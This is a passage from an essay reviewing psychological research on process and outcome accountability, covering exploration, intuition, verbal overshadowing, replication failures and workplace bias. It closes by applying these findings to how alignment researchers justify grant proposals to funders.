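Some students expected to justify their profits to a researcher, some their strategy, some both, and some neither. The analysis left out 16 students whose answers to check questions suggested that they had misunderstood what they would have to justify. Having to justify profits made students 48% more likely to stop exploring for good at any given point, while having to justify their strategy made them about 39% less likely to do so.

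However, students who had to justify only their strategy didn't spend significantly more rounds exploring than students who had to justify nothing. Having to justify one's strategy made a clear difference only among students who also had to justify their profits. Process accountability seems to have offset the caution that came from answering for results, but there is little sign that it made people more adventurous on its own. Exploring more also isn't always better judgment, since a student who keeps moving the stand after finding the best corner loses money.

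Two surveys of employees, most of them managers or specialists, give weaker support. In the first, with 361 people, those who felt more accountable for how they worked reported somewhat more work on unfamiliar tasks. In the second, with 438 people, those who felt more accountable for how they worked reported more exploration, and those who felt more accountable for results reported more reliance on familiar methods. The associations were small, and causation could run the other way, because people who take on new tasks probably have to explain themselves more often. In the first survey, people who felt strongly accountable for both reported the most exploration, but the second survey didn't find this.

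The lemonade stand and tournament findings are less contradictory than they seem. The lemonade students had no official method for choosing a strategy. They could excuse an ordinary result by pointing to the previous manager's profits, but this wouldn't explain why they had never tried another street. The process forecasters had learned approved guidelines in a course and knew that applying them would count. In Tetlock's model, both groups looked for reasoning they could easily defend. People can defend having looked at several options when there is no approved procedure, but when there is one, they can simply defend having followed it.

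### When results come late or not at all

The tournament suited outcome accountability unusually well, because every question had a definite answer and people learned their results several times a month. Chang and colleagues leave open whether outcome accountability would do as well with fewer chances to learn. If one analyst is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions and another on 60%, the worse analyst will have the better record about 24% of the time after ten questions each, so an agency that promotes people at that point will often promote the wrong one. After 137 questions, the worse analyst will have the better record less than 4% of the time.

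When results take years, organisations tend to measure something they can observe sooner. The agency might count how many officials read each report, and its analysts would learn to write reports that officials enjoy. Sluga warns that a poor enough substitute for the real outcome may distort people's work as much as process accountability does, or more. People who answer for such a substitute face the disadvantages of outcome accountability without the chance to learn what works.

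Process accountability can still go wrong. Chang and colleagues could choose sensible guidelines and behaviours to reward because they had three years of scored forecasts. Where nobody ever sees the results, nobody can check whether the approved procedure works, and people may become skilled at following a useless one. A reviewer who never learns which arguments were correct may likewise come to reward the ones that are merely well written. The readers in the tournament were usually right to be persuaded, but they had been able to compare forecasts with events. Without that feedback, asking an open question about someone's reasoning seems safer than grading them against a checklist, because it gives them less to copy. Open questions are also closer to what most of the older experiments tested.

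People can get some results sooner by making predictions along the way. A team of alignment researchers, for example, can write down probabilities for the possible results of next month's experiment. A reviewer could score these predictions and also ask open questions about the reasoning behind the project, much like the tournament's hybrid arrangement. The scores would measure how well the team understands the systems it can test today, but not whether its methods will work on later ones. A team that answers for its scores might also start to prefer experiments whose results are easy to predict.

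## What happens when good judgment is hard to put into words?

Asking someone an open question about their reasoning is useful only if they can answer it. An intelligence analyst who has read thousands of reports may correctly sense that a new one is forged without being able to say what gave it away. Process accountability could make her worse at her job if, expecting to justify her judgment, she drops the suspicion and relies on things she can explain, such as the date and the letterhead.

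### Adding up features and remembering cases

The three experiments by de Langhe and colleagues are the best-known evidence that the benefit of process accountability depends on how people reach their judgments. As Sluga describes the task, participants played a marketing manager predicting the popularity of phones designed for elderly people. The phones differed in colour, size, shape and keypad layout. After each prediction, participants saw the phone's actual popularity, so they could learn as they went.

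Some participants knew that they would see one of the phones again and have to explain how they could tell its popularity, and that only the quality of their argument would count. Others knew that only their accuracy would count.

In one version of the task, which psychologists call elemental, each feature adds a fixed amount to a phone's popularity. In the other version, called configural, the effect of a feature depends on the phone's other features. This made-up example with two features shows the difference:

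| Phone | Popularity, elemental | Popularity, configural |
|---|---|---|
| Small and red | 8 | 8 |
| Small and blue | 14 | 14 |
| Large and red | 12 | 12 |
| Large and blue | 18 | 6 |

In the elemental column, blue is always worth 6 points and large 4, so someone who has seen only the first three phones can work out that the large blue one will score 8 + 6 + 4 = 18. In the configural column, the same sum is wrong by 12 points. Blue has no fixed value there, because it adds 6 points to a small phone and takes 6 away from a large one. With four features, people often do better to remember phones they have already seen and predict that a similar one will be about as popular.

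Process accountability made people more accurate than outcome accountability in the elemental task, but not in the configural one. According to De Langhe and colleagues, people who expect to explain a prediction look for the weight of each feature, which helps them predict well in the elemental task. In the configural task, people rely on similar cases, which come to mind more or less automatically, so trying to be systematic doesn't help. The gain in the elemental task came mainly from people who scored low on analytic intelligence or didn't much like thinking systematically, apparently because process accountability got them to do what the others were already doing.

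Process accountability didn't make people worse at the configural task, so the experiments don't show that having to explain oneself damages intuition. Some configural rules can also be put into words, such as "blue helps small phones and hurts large ones", though a rule for four interacting features would be much harder to discover and explain.

Even the gain in the elemental task may be smaller than it seemed. Sluga repeated that version at the same university, with the original instructions and advice from one of the original researchers. People accountable for their process were again more accurate and reported more systematic thinking, but both differences were about half their original size and could have been due to chance. Sluga also tried a version in which two of the four features had no effect on popularity. Irrelevant facts had misled accountable people in the experiment on the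 student Robert, but did them no special harm here, perhaps because participants could learn from feedback that the features didn't matter.

*Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) tested the stronger claim that having to explain a judgment pushes people away from remembered cases and towards explicit rules. Its 144 participants estimated how poisonous imaginary bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from features such as leg length and number of spots. The task was strongly configural, meaning that the effect of one feature depended heavily on the others. Raising the most important feature by one step added about 0.5 to the toxicity if two of the other features were at zero, and more than 6 if both were at their maximum.

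Over 250 practice rounds, one group had to stop at 20 random points and explain their estimate well enough for another person to reproduce it. A second group only had to divide their estimate among the four features, and a third did neither. On new bugs, the groups' typical errors were 6.2, 5.7 and 5.5 points, respectively, but the data were over five times as likely if the groups didn't really differ as if they did. About half of the people who had to explain themselves still relied on remembered bugs. In all three groups, people who relied on remembered bugs were more accurate than those who added up features.

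Having to explain their judgments didn't help the 110 people who did an elemental version of the task either. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that the earlier experiments may have found a difference because answering for results made people worse, not because answering for reasoning made them better. But all their participants received feedback and were paid for accuracy, so having an audience may have made little further difference.

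They also rated how much useful information each explanation contained, and the ratings were almost unrelated to how well the writers did. The correlation was −0.03 in the configural task and 0.16 in the elemental one. A reviewer who had only the explanations would have learned very little about whose estimates to trust. The outside forecasters in the tournament got more out of other people's reasons, but those reasons often contained facts about the world that a reader could use.

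### Giving reasons without an audience

The fear that explanation spoils judgment comes mostly from experiments without accountability. In Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler's *Thinking Too Much* (1991), students tasted five strawberry jams that trained tasters had ranked for a consumer magazine. The ratings of students who only rated the jams agreed moderately well with the tasters' rankings, with an average correlation of 0.55. For students who first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, the average correlation was 0.11.

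Wilson and Schooler argue that people don't know all the reasons for their preferences. When asked for reasons, they think of the ones that are easiest to put into words, such as a jam's chunkiness, and then adjust their preferences to fit. If those reasons aren't the important ones, the new preferences are worse than the old ones.

In later research by Wilson and colleagues, people who had analysed their reasons before choosing something were less satisfied with their choice afterwards. That is harder to dismiss as a difference in taste than a student disagreeing with an expert about jam, which arguably isn't a mistake.

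Describing something can also interfere with recognising it. In a 1990 experiment by Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler, people watched a video of a bank robbery. Some later wrote a description of the robber's face while others did an unrelated task. Everyone then tried to pick the robber out of a line-up, and those who had written a description were about 25 percentage points less likely to succeed. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler called this verbal overshadowing.

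In 2014, about thirty laboratories repeated the experiment using a plan they had published in advance. People who described the face straight after the video identified the robber 4 percentage points less often than the comparison group. When they wrote the description 20 minutes later, shortly before the line-up, the difference was 16 percentage points. The effect seems to be real but smaller than first reported, and to depend heavily on timing. Because the robber was in every line-up, we can't tell from the experiment whether describing the face made people's memory worse or made them more reluctant to pick anyone.

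Neither experiment tested accountability. The jam tasters had to give reasons for a feeling, and the witnesses had to describe a face, but neither group was preparing to defend a judgment to someone who might disagree. Accountable people don't necessarily have to list their reasons before deciding, and they may work harder because they expect questions. The extra effort could make up for the harm done by putting a judgment into words.

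### Adding an audience

*The Accountable Animal* (Eskenazi, 2015) tested whether an audience has the same effect as a request for reasons. Business students looked at 20 printed advertisements and estimated, on a scale from 1 to 9, how much a group of their peers had liked each one. Their own gut reactions were a fairly good guide, since students tend to like the same advertisements. In a similar earlier study by McMackin and Slovic, people who thought of reasons before estimating did worse than people who didn't.

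Some of Eskenazi's students expected to justify how they made their estimates, in writing and possibly in an interview. In the second of three experiments, another group expected an interview about their scores. Eskenazi also varied whether students earned more for accurate estimates.

The third experiment used the same advertisements but different peers, who had been told to spend at least 30 seconds weighing reasons for and against each one. The students knew this, and their own first reactions were now a poorer guide. The table shows the average error of students paid for accuracy, in points on the nine-point scale.

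| How the peers had rated the advertisements | Answering for process | Answering for results | Answering to nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely (98 students) | 1.39 | not tested | 1.20 |
| Freely (132 students) | 1.49 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| By weighing reasons (96 students) | 1.42 | not tested | 1.65 |

Students who had to explain how they made their estimates did worse when their peers had gone by feelings, and better when their peers had gone by reasons. A general cause such as nervousness can't easily account for both results. Students who were accountable for their scores did no worse than those who weren't accountable to anyone, so the interview itself wasn't the problem. The students judged on their scores could trust their gut reactions because nobody was going to ask where those reactions came from.

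The harm appeared only in comparison with students who already had a reason to try because they were paid for accuracy. Among unpaid students, those who had to explain themselves did about as well as those who answered to nobody. Eskenazi thinks accountability made students try harder but also turned them away from their feelings, and that these effects roughly cancelled out. Most professionals already have some reason to do well, so the comparison with paid students is probably more relevant to them.

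The differences are small, at most about a quarter of a point on a nine-point scale, and the one in the first experiment only just reached statistical significance. The task also isn't typical of expert work, because guessing what classmates like requires only similar taste, whereas the analyst's suspicion about the forged report comes from years of reading real ones.

### Problems that people solve by insight

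People sometimes solve a problem suddenly and can't say how they did it. Psychologists study this with puzzles that people tend to approach the wrong way. In one kind, the solver has to correct a false equation, written in matchstick Roman numerals, by moving a single match. The equation III = III + III looks impossible to anyone who tries to change the numbers. The solution is to turn the upright match of the plus sign sideways, which gives III = III = III. In another kind, the solver has to find a word that goes with three others, such as "glass" for "broken", "clear" and "eye".

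Eskenazi had found that people solved fewer of the word puzzles when they expected to explain their approach. Sluga therefore predicted that people would do better on such puzzles if they were held accountable for how many they solved. In an experiment with matchstick puzzles, people accountable for their strategy (the process group) did somewhat worse than people accountable for the number they solved (the outcome group), but the evidence was weak. The process group also gave up early more often, probably because their bonus depended entirely on how well they described their strategy. When Sluga gave everyone a small reward for each solution in a follow-up experiment, the process group did slightly better than the outcome group.

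With word puzzles, the results depended on how well the students knew English, a second language for most of them. The outcome group did better than the process group among students with a strong vocabulary, but worse among the rest. Sluga considers the students with good English more relevant because the puzzles require a large vocabulary, but would want the result repeated with native speakers. Process accountability made no overall difference compared with no accountability, even though the experiment used Eskenazi's puzzles and much the same procedure.

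The evidence was weaker for the explanation behind the prediction than for the prediction itself. The explanation assumed that people who must explain themselves think more deliberately, and that deliberate thinking gets in the way of insight. In Sluga's experiments, people held accountable for their process didn't report more deliberate thinking, and those who did think deliberately solved slightly more puzzles, if anything. Insight may depend on deliberate thinking more than it seems to.

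Puzzles with one right answer are also unlike most creative work. Sluga reports that in the experiment on product ideas by Häusser and colleagues, people who answered to nobody produced more unique ideas than those who were accountable for their process, their results or both. The average idea was about equally creative in every group, so the difference matters if an organisation needs one unusual idea and can throw the rest away. Sluga also quotes the computer scientist Alan Kay, who warned Disney executives that they could kill the geese that lay the golden eggs by asking them to explain just how they would make the eggs.

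### When does an unexplained judgment deserve trust?

Even if explanation does some harm, an organisation can't trust everyone who has a strong feeling. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein discussed how to tell good intuition from bad in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman was known for studying errors in intuitive judgment, and Klein for studying experts such as fire commanders who make good decisions quickly without comparing options. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed.

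Kahneman and Klein concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Experienced nurses in newborn intensive care can sometimes tell that a baby has an infection before a blood test shows it. They see many babies, the signs are fairly consistent, and they soon find out who was ill. Stock pickers also get plenty of feedback, but the public information they use contains few reliable clues to future prices, so decades of practice teach them little. They may still feel as sure as the nurses do, and Kahneman and Klein warned that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

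This only partly answers the worry about the analyst. If she has often learned afterwards which reports were forged, her agency should take her suspicion seriously even though she can't explain it. If she has never learned this, she may just have become used to her own habits. Her agency can find out which is the case, without understanding her intuition, by mixing known forgeries with genuine reports and counting how many she catches.

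Scientists rely on a similar intuition, which they often call research taste, when they choose what to work on. Many would find it hard to say why one problem seems promising and another dull. How far research taste meets Kahneman and Klein's test depends on what the researcher is trying to predict. Someone who runs several small experiments a week can develop a good sense of which ones will give a clear result, because they find out within days. Researchers get far less practice at judging which problems will still matter in ten years. A researcher who starts two major projects a year will have started only twenty after a decade, and won't yet know how the later ones turned out.

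The feedback is also lopsided, because researchers see how the problems they chose turned out but much less often learn how the ones they rejected would have. Someone who rejects every good but strange idea may therefore never discover the mistake.

Kahneman and Klein retell a story about a doctor who was admired for sensing which patients would develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands in between, so he was probably infecting them himself. Similarly, a famous scientist who calls a problem promising can draw talented students and money to it. The students' results then seem to confirm the scientist's taste, though the same students might have done as well with another problem.

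Alignment researchers can probably trust their taste on technical questions, such as whether an experiment on today's models will work or which of two explanations for a model's behaviour will hold up in another test, because they can check those guesses quickly and often. They have much less reason to trust it on whether the work will make more capable future systems safer, since hardly anyone has had feedback on that. Researchers mostly get feedback through citations, job offers and the approval of colleagues, so someone whose taste is admired in the field may mainly have learned what other alignment researchers find interesting.

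Asking researchers for reasons, for example in a theory of impact, lets other people look for mistakes, which they can't do with a hunch, but it doesn't create the missing feedback. The experiments with jams and advertisements also suggest that researchers who have to give reasons may drift towards problems that are easy to justify. A reviewer could reduce this risk by asking which past projects the new one resembles and how those turned out. Someone who judges by remembered cases can probably answer that more honestly than a question about general principles, and the reviewer can check whether the cases were successes.

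## Do the findings replicate, and do they hold at work?

Advice on how to question people such as intelligence analysts and alignment researchers about their work assumes that the laboratory findings are real and apply on the job. Both assumptions could be wrong. Most of the founding experiments were small, Tetlock ran many of them, and few people have repeated them. In several recent studies with thousands of participants, accountability had no detectable effect on the judgments it was supposed to improve.

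### Small experiments with students

Tetlock's 1983 murder-case experiment had 72 participants, according to Schillemans (2022) in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*. It combined two orders of evidence with early, late or no accountability, so it had at least six groups, averaging at most 12 people each.

The 1989 experiment on political attitudes was larger, but it still had only about 40 people in each of its eight groups. Suppose accountability really raises complexity by 0.3 standard deviations, a modest but useful effect. An experiment comparing two groups of 40 would find a statistically significant difference only about a quarter of the time. The difference would have to be at least 0.44 standard deviations to be significant, so every experiment that succeeded would exaggerate the effect by nearly half or more. If journals mostly publish the successes,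 readers will think the effect is large and dependable.

The main 1989 result was larger than this, at roughly 0.9 standard deviations, and chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But with groups of 40, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.4.

Repeating the experiments with more people would narrow this range. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of Tetlock's 1983 experiments, which would repeat the original procedure with new participants. The same may be true of the 1989 experiments on political attitudes and on the student Robert, though this is less certain. Psychologists have repeated plenty of other work. FORRT's replication atlas, which can be searched at *Has this study been replicated?*, covers more than 4,400 original findings. Sluga notes that research on process and outcome accountability also has almost no independent replications.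 Of the few related replication attempts, the one on process accountability and losing projects failed, and those on decoys and on Staw's escalation experiment had mixed results.

The participants and settings are another weakness. Schillemans cites the review by Aleksovska and colleagues, in which 83% of the research took place in laboratories and 73% used students. The same review found consistently larger effects among students than among professionals, perhaps because students are more compliant or have more room to improve on tasks that professionals already do carefully. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, the meta-analysis of nine experiments, found no field experiments to include.

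*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, an experiment in which students screened job applicants, predicts that professional recruiters would show the same pattern of results, because people respond to accountability in much the same way everywhere. But it also predicts that the size and even the direction of hiring bias will depend on the organisation, the law and the mix of applicants. If this is right, an employer can't learn much from the general pattern about whether accountability will reduce bias in a particular office.

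Laboratory studies also mostly use one-off tasks and audiences with little power over the participants, which probably makes conformity look weaker than it is at work. But people get used to being questioned, so an effect that appears in the first half hour may not last until the second year. *Does Accountability Always Work?* (Roddel, 2021) describes research from the University of Notre Dame on why people find it hard to keep suppressing a bias from one decision to the next. It suggests that organisations may relax accountability too early, because people who have just judged fairly no longer seem to need it.

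### Loss aversion

One of the more recent successes was on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. Someone who refuses a coin toss that would win them $15 or lose them $10 gives up an average gain of $2.50, probably because the possible loss matters more to them than the possible win. *The effect of accountability on loss aversion* (Vieider, 2009) found that people were less loss averse when they expected to justify their choices. Vieider's explanation was that accountability makes people think harder, which puts a rational check on their emotional reaction to losing. *Risk-taking for others under accountability* (Pahlke, Strasser and Vieider, 2012) found a similar reduction when people's choices also affected somebody else's money.

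Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023), in *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, set out to learn whether process or outcome accountability was responsible for reducing loss aversion. In two experiments, neither had any effect. They therefore ran a third, which closely matched Vieider's materials and procedures and had nearly twice as many participants, and again found no effect. A Bayesian test, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, gave what they call substantial evidence that accountability made no difference. By the usual convention, this means the data were at least three times as likely if accountability had no effect as if it had one.

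A null result like this may mean that accountability has no effect on the judgment in question. But the manipulation may also have been too weak to make participants feel very accountable, or the researchers may have tested accountability in conditions where it wouldn't be expected to help, based on Lerner and Tetlock's review or Simonson and Nye's principle about which errors extra thought can fix.

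For loss aversion, the most likely explanation is that there is no real effect. The third experiment used much the same manipulation and task as Vieider's original study, so if either was unsuitable, the original shouldn't have found an effect. Vieider's study with Pahlke and Strasser is some evidence that the effect is real, but it wasn't done by an independent team, and its participants were also deciding for another person. People may feel more need to justify risks they take with someone else's money.

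The failure is also a reason to be somewhat less confident than before 2023 in Vieider's 2011 finding that accountability, unlike payment, reduced preference reversals caused by wording. Nobody has shown that finding to be wrong, and it came from a different experiment, but it relied on a similar idea about people thinking harder and checking their first reactions.

### Regulators and judges

Schillemans came closest to repeating one of Tetlock's founding experiments, with Dutch professionals among the participants. He replaced the murder case with the bankruptcy of a semi-public organisation whose chief executive was suspected of mismanagement. Participants read 18 pieces of information, half pointing towards guilt and half away from it. They couldn't take notes or go back. They then rated the likelihood of mismanagement from 0 to 100 and justified their advice with everything relevant they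 could remember.

The study used three samples: 86 students, 77 regulatory professionals, and 85 judges and other legal professionals. In the first two samples, accountability was unrelated to any of the outcomes. But Schillemans talked to participants afterwards and found that some had missed or ignored the message, given among other information, that somebody would assess their judgment.

For the judges and lawyers, he made the accountability more obvious. Those held accountable expected to explain themselves face to face to their peers and to professors in the workshop they were attending. This time, accountable participants recalled more of the arguments correctly and made fewer mistakes. If the two groups were about equal in size, the reported tests imply differences of roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. Accountability did not significantly affect whether participants connected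 the evidence or just listed it.

This is good evidence that a weak manipulation can hide an effect, and it's encouraging that the effect appeared among experienced professionals. It isn't conclusive, because the third experiment changed the participants as well as the manipulation, and trying a stronger version after two failures gave another chance of a positive result by luck. The professionals also knew that the case was invented and that they risked only embarrassment.

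The study provides less evidence on Tetlock's original finding, that accountability stops people from clinging to first impressions. Tetlock's participants waited two minutes before recalling the evidence. Schillemans's judged immediately and gave too much weight to what they had read last, not first. In the first two samples, people who read the incriminating evidence last judged the executive more harshly, and the order affected the professionals, if anything, slightly more than the students. According to the paper's summary, accountability prevented this bias too, but the results include no figures for that effect.

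The professionals did make only half as many mistakes as the students. Almost half the professionals recalled the evidence without error, compared with 8% of the students. The professionals may be more careful in general, or they may just have found a case about mismanagement more familiar. Either way, job experience seems to have improved their accuracy without protecting them from the effects of order.

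### Biases that people don't notice

Two other groups of researchers tested accountability on biases that people may not notice in themselves. In *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* (2022), Axt, Yang and Deshpande asked people to admit or reject applicants to an imaginary honour society. Each application included grades, interview scores and a photograph. In this task, attractive applicants are typically about 9% more likely to get in than equally qualified but less attractive ones.

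Across two experiments with 6,292 participants, Axt and colleagues compared six ways of reducing this favouritism. One was a warning that researchers would review participants' performance for errors. In three surveys beforehand, 47% to 49% of people predicted the warning would work. It changed the favouritism by just 0.03 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.004 in the other.

The manipulation may have been too weak, since the participants expected their answers to be checked but didn't expect to have to explain them in conversation. But a stronger one might also have failed. People who say they don't want to use an applicant's looks, or say they haven't, still show the bias on average. If they aren't aware that a photograph is affecting them, they can think hard about how to defend their decisions and still find nothing to correct. They will point to the applicant's grades and interview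 score, which are respectable reasons.

Other evidence supports this interpretation. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, review research in which financial incentives didn't reduce favouritism towards attractive people either, but practice with feedback did. If people had just been careless, money should have helped. Feedback shows them mistakes that they couldn't see by trying harder. Axt and To still consider accountability worth trying against discrimination, and cite an experiment in which it made people share resources more fairly between their own group and another.

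In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025) studied how people judge someone whose wrongdoing benefits them. In their first experiment, nearly 700 participants typed out tongue twisters and then learned that they had made almost twice as many mistakes as another participant. A supposed third person divided a £1 penalty between the two. Some participants lost 25 pence while the better typist lost 75, which was unfair but in their favor. Others lost 75 pence, which was fair. When people gain from an unfair decision, they tend to judge the character of the person who made it too kindly.

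In the first experiment, the bias disappeared when Lu and colleagues explained it to participants beforehand and told them to judge by norms such as fairness instead of their own interests. Accountability didn't reduce it in any of three further studies with 2,239 participants in total. Combining the explanation with accountability in a last study of 641 people didn't reduce it either, even though the explanation had worked on its own. This suggests that the success of the first experiment may depend on details of the task. Participants in that experiment had also just confirmed that they understood what an unbiased answer would be, so some may have given the answer that the researchers wanted.

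Lu and colleagues suggest that accountability is especially unlikely to work when it lacks outside scrutiny or consequences. Their online participants had to justify their judgments in writing but had little reason to fear anyone's reaction. In an earlier experiment they cite, people who expected a researcher to interview them stopped favouring those who shared their attitudes. This contrast again suggests that Lu and colleagues' manipulation was weak, although the two experiments also involved different biases.

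Researchers could investigate this more systematically instead of arguing over each null result. Sluga proposes collecting the full instructions from many experiments and asking new participants to rate them, for instance on how much control they seem to leave the participant. If these ratings predicted which experiments had found large effects, weak or clumsy instructions would explain many of the failures. Otherwise, that explanation would be less plausible.

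### Performance ratings and pay

The largest test, *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (*Psychological Science*, July 2026), covered 3,266 managers at a company who rated 17,149 employees. The researchers registered their analyses in advance. They found no evidence that an accountability intervention of the kind a company might typically use narrowed the gap between the ratings of White employees and those of racial minorities.

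The sample was large enough to make a missed effect unlikely. If half the managers received the intervention and three in ten employees belonged to a minority, an experiment of this size would have about an 80% chance of detecting a change of a tenth of a standard deviation in the gap. This estimate ignores the fact that employees with the same manager tend to get similar ratings. An experiment with two groups of 40 people would have the same chance only if the difference between them were about six times as large.

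The researchers also doubt that inattentive managers or ineffective wording explain the result. Similar wording changed people's hypothetical decisions in a supplementary online experiment, but the message had no detectable effect on the gap in real ratings.

One reason may be that the managers were already accountable. Unlike the comparison group in a typical laboratory experiment, managers normally put their names on their ratings and may have to defend them to their own bosses or to a disappointed employee. The intervention could only add to this accountability, whereas for participants in an online experiment it may have been the only reason to be careful. Alignment researchers who already write grant proposals and publish under their own names are more like these managers than like laboratory participants.

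The intervention also probably came too late to meet Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. A manager who has worked with someone for a year has formed an opinion of them long before receiving the rating form, and may have to explain any change from last year's rating. Extra pressure to justify the rating could lead the manager to defend that opinion instead of re-examining it.

The gap may come from how managers assign work rather than how they fill in the form. If they give their White employees the projects that bring in the most money, they can rate everybody's results quite accurately and still produce a gap. To close that gap, the intervention would have had to change how managers assign work months earlier. Because accurate ratings can still differ between groups, the experiment doesn't show that accountability failed to improve the ratings. It may have made managers more careful in ways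 that affected all employees equally.

A study of another company seems to point the other way. In *Accounting for the Gap*, Castilla (2015) tracked the performance-based rewards of almost 9,000 employees at a large private company before and after top management introduced new accountability and transparency procedures. Before the change, women, ethnic minorities and employees born outside the United States received smaller rewards than American-born white men with the same performance scores, job and manager. The gap was smaller after the change.

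The whole company changed its procedures, so there was no similar group that carried on as before. For example, a 40% cut to every bonus in the year of the reform would shrink an average gap of $500 between equally rated men and women to $300, even if managers treated everyone as before. Castilla could adjust for many differences between employees, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out every other change in the same period. Managers who cared about equal pay might also have changed their behaviour without the new procedures, and their concern could be why the company adopted them. In an experiment that randomly assigned managers to the old or new procedures, a bonus cut or a change in attitudes would affect both groups about equally.

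Even if the reform caused the improvement, accountability may explain only part of it, because the company introduced transparency at the same time. Managers may set pay differently when others can see it, even if no one asks them to explain their decisions.

The two studies also measured different decisions. Castilla compared the rewards of people with equal ratings, while the 2026 experiment measured the ratings themselves. A manager who gives two employees the same score but different bonuses can see the discrepancy and would have trouble explaining it. It's much harder to see that one of the scores should have been higher, because nobody knows the correct score. This difference fits Simonson and Nye's principle that accountability works better when people can tell which answer will look more rational. It also means a company could eliminate the gap Castilla measured and still pay people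 unfairly, if its ratings were unfair.

### Which findings deserve confidence?

Some of the null results count against the theory more than others. The failed replication on loss aversion is a problem for the claim that accountability generally makes people check their emotional reactions. The studies of attractiveness and performance ratings mostly count against a cruder belief, common among organisations, that knowing somebody is checking is enough to make people judge more fairly. Lerner and Tetlock had already rejected that belief in 1999. But a theory is hard to test if every failure can be explained by an unmet condition, and few of these explanations came with advance predictions.

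People probably pay more attention when they expect questions. Schillemans says longer decision times are the most frequently reported effect of accountability in the literature, and the judges and lawyers in his study remembered more of the case when they were accountable. But attention doesn't guarantee accuracy, as the predictions about Robert showed, so any claim that accountability improves judgment needs evidence from the particular kind of task.

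The finding that people conform to a known audience also has fairly good support, partly because the evidence doesn't come only from Tetlock. The studies that Wood and Quinn pooled found similar shifts, as did the thesis on job appraisals.

There is less evidence that accountability to an audience with unknown views leads to preemptive self-criticism. That evidence relies heavily on Tetlock's own experiments, and Schillemans found no change in reasoning style even when accountability improved recall. However, his measure was crude and mainly distinguished connected prose from bullet points. The evidence for defensive bolstering is similarly uncertain. The 1989 experiment is the most direct evidence, and related research on escalation has only partly replicated.

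Repeating the 1989 experiment would help a lot to answer both questions. Researchers would need about 175 people in each of the eight groups, or 1,400 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between any two groups. Lu and colleagues recruited more people than that for their accountability studies.

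## How are alignment researchers likely to respond to funders?

An alignment researcher applying for a grant has far more at stake than a student in a laboratory experiment. The funder may decide whether the researcher has a salary next year, and there are few other funders to try. Nobody has run Tetlock's experiments on grant applicants in this field, so any prediction has to start from what funders ask, when they ask it, and what applicants already know about the funders.

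### What applicants have to justify

Open Philanthropy, one of the main funders, renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and said its mission would stay the same (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Earlier that year, it had invited proposals for technical research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes 21 research areas. Staff starred eight favourites, such as experiments on whether models pretend to be aligned during training, and put a dagger beside three for which they would set a high bar: conceptual work on the risks from AI, new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems, and designs for more transparent models. They advised anyone considering several areas to avoid those with daggers and ideally choose one with a star.

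Applicants first sent a 300-word expression of interest for grants that typically ranged from $50,000 to $5 million. If staff invited them to continue, they sent research plans, a timeline and a budget, and for larger grants they also discussed the staff's main concerns. Staff explained the funder's motivations at length and warned that they might ask applicants to connect their proposals to those motivations.

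The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran a fund called the Alignment Project with a coalition of companies, charities and other governments. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, applicants had 500 words to describe a problem, and the institute suggested they cover why it mattered to the published research priorities, how they would solve it and what was new about their approach. Reviewers judged relevance, feasibility, innovation, the team and "actionability", which included pathways for impact. Shortlisted applicants then spent three or four weeks improving their proposals with a Research Sponsor, an expert the institute assigned to them. In the first round, UK AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute has since said it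 is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organises grants on behalf of the investor Jaan Tallinn, who publishes his philanthropic priorities before each round. A group of "Recommenders" evaluates the applications, and its members change from round to round. In an older form, the *SFF Charity Funding Rolling Application*, SFF asked organisations to describe in one to three sentences their plan for "improving humanity's long term prospects for survival and flourishing".

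Individuals seeking small grants usually applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, which made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, averaging a little over $40,000. Its managers closed it in 2026, and EA Funds, which hosted it, started a Transformative AI Fund to do similar work. Some of the old managers still make grants through the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. That fund's *Our grantmaking process* says its managers are most excited by people with a clear theory of change (another name for a theory of impact), though they will consider vaguer cases. All these funders have wanted a theory of impact in some form.

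The funders differ much more in what happens after they award a grant. UK AISI normally paid grantees monthly in arrears, once they had reported on milestones, and used a final report to check whether they had met all the agreed outcomes. Funders could stop paying or ask for a partial refund if a grantee failed to complete a project without a valid reason (UK AISI, *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). By contrast, SFF has no reporting requirements of its own and generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, although the organisation that pays out the money may require reports (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026). Anyone who wants more money from SFF submits a new application, probably to different Recommenders.

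### How well funders meet the conditions for self-criticism

One of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions for self-critical thought is that the audience has a legitimate reason to ask. Funders easily meet this condition, because researchers come to them for money and few people would deny that a donor may ask how the money will help. Applicants could still see a particular question as illegitimate if they think the question doesn't suit their work.

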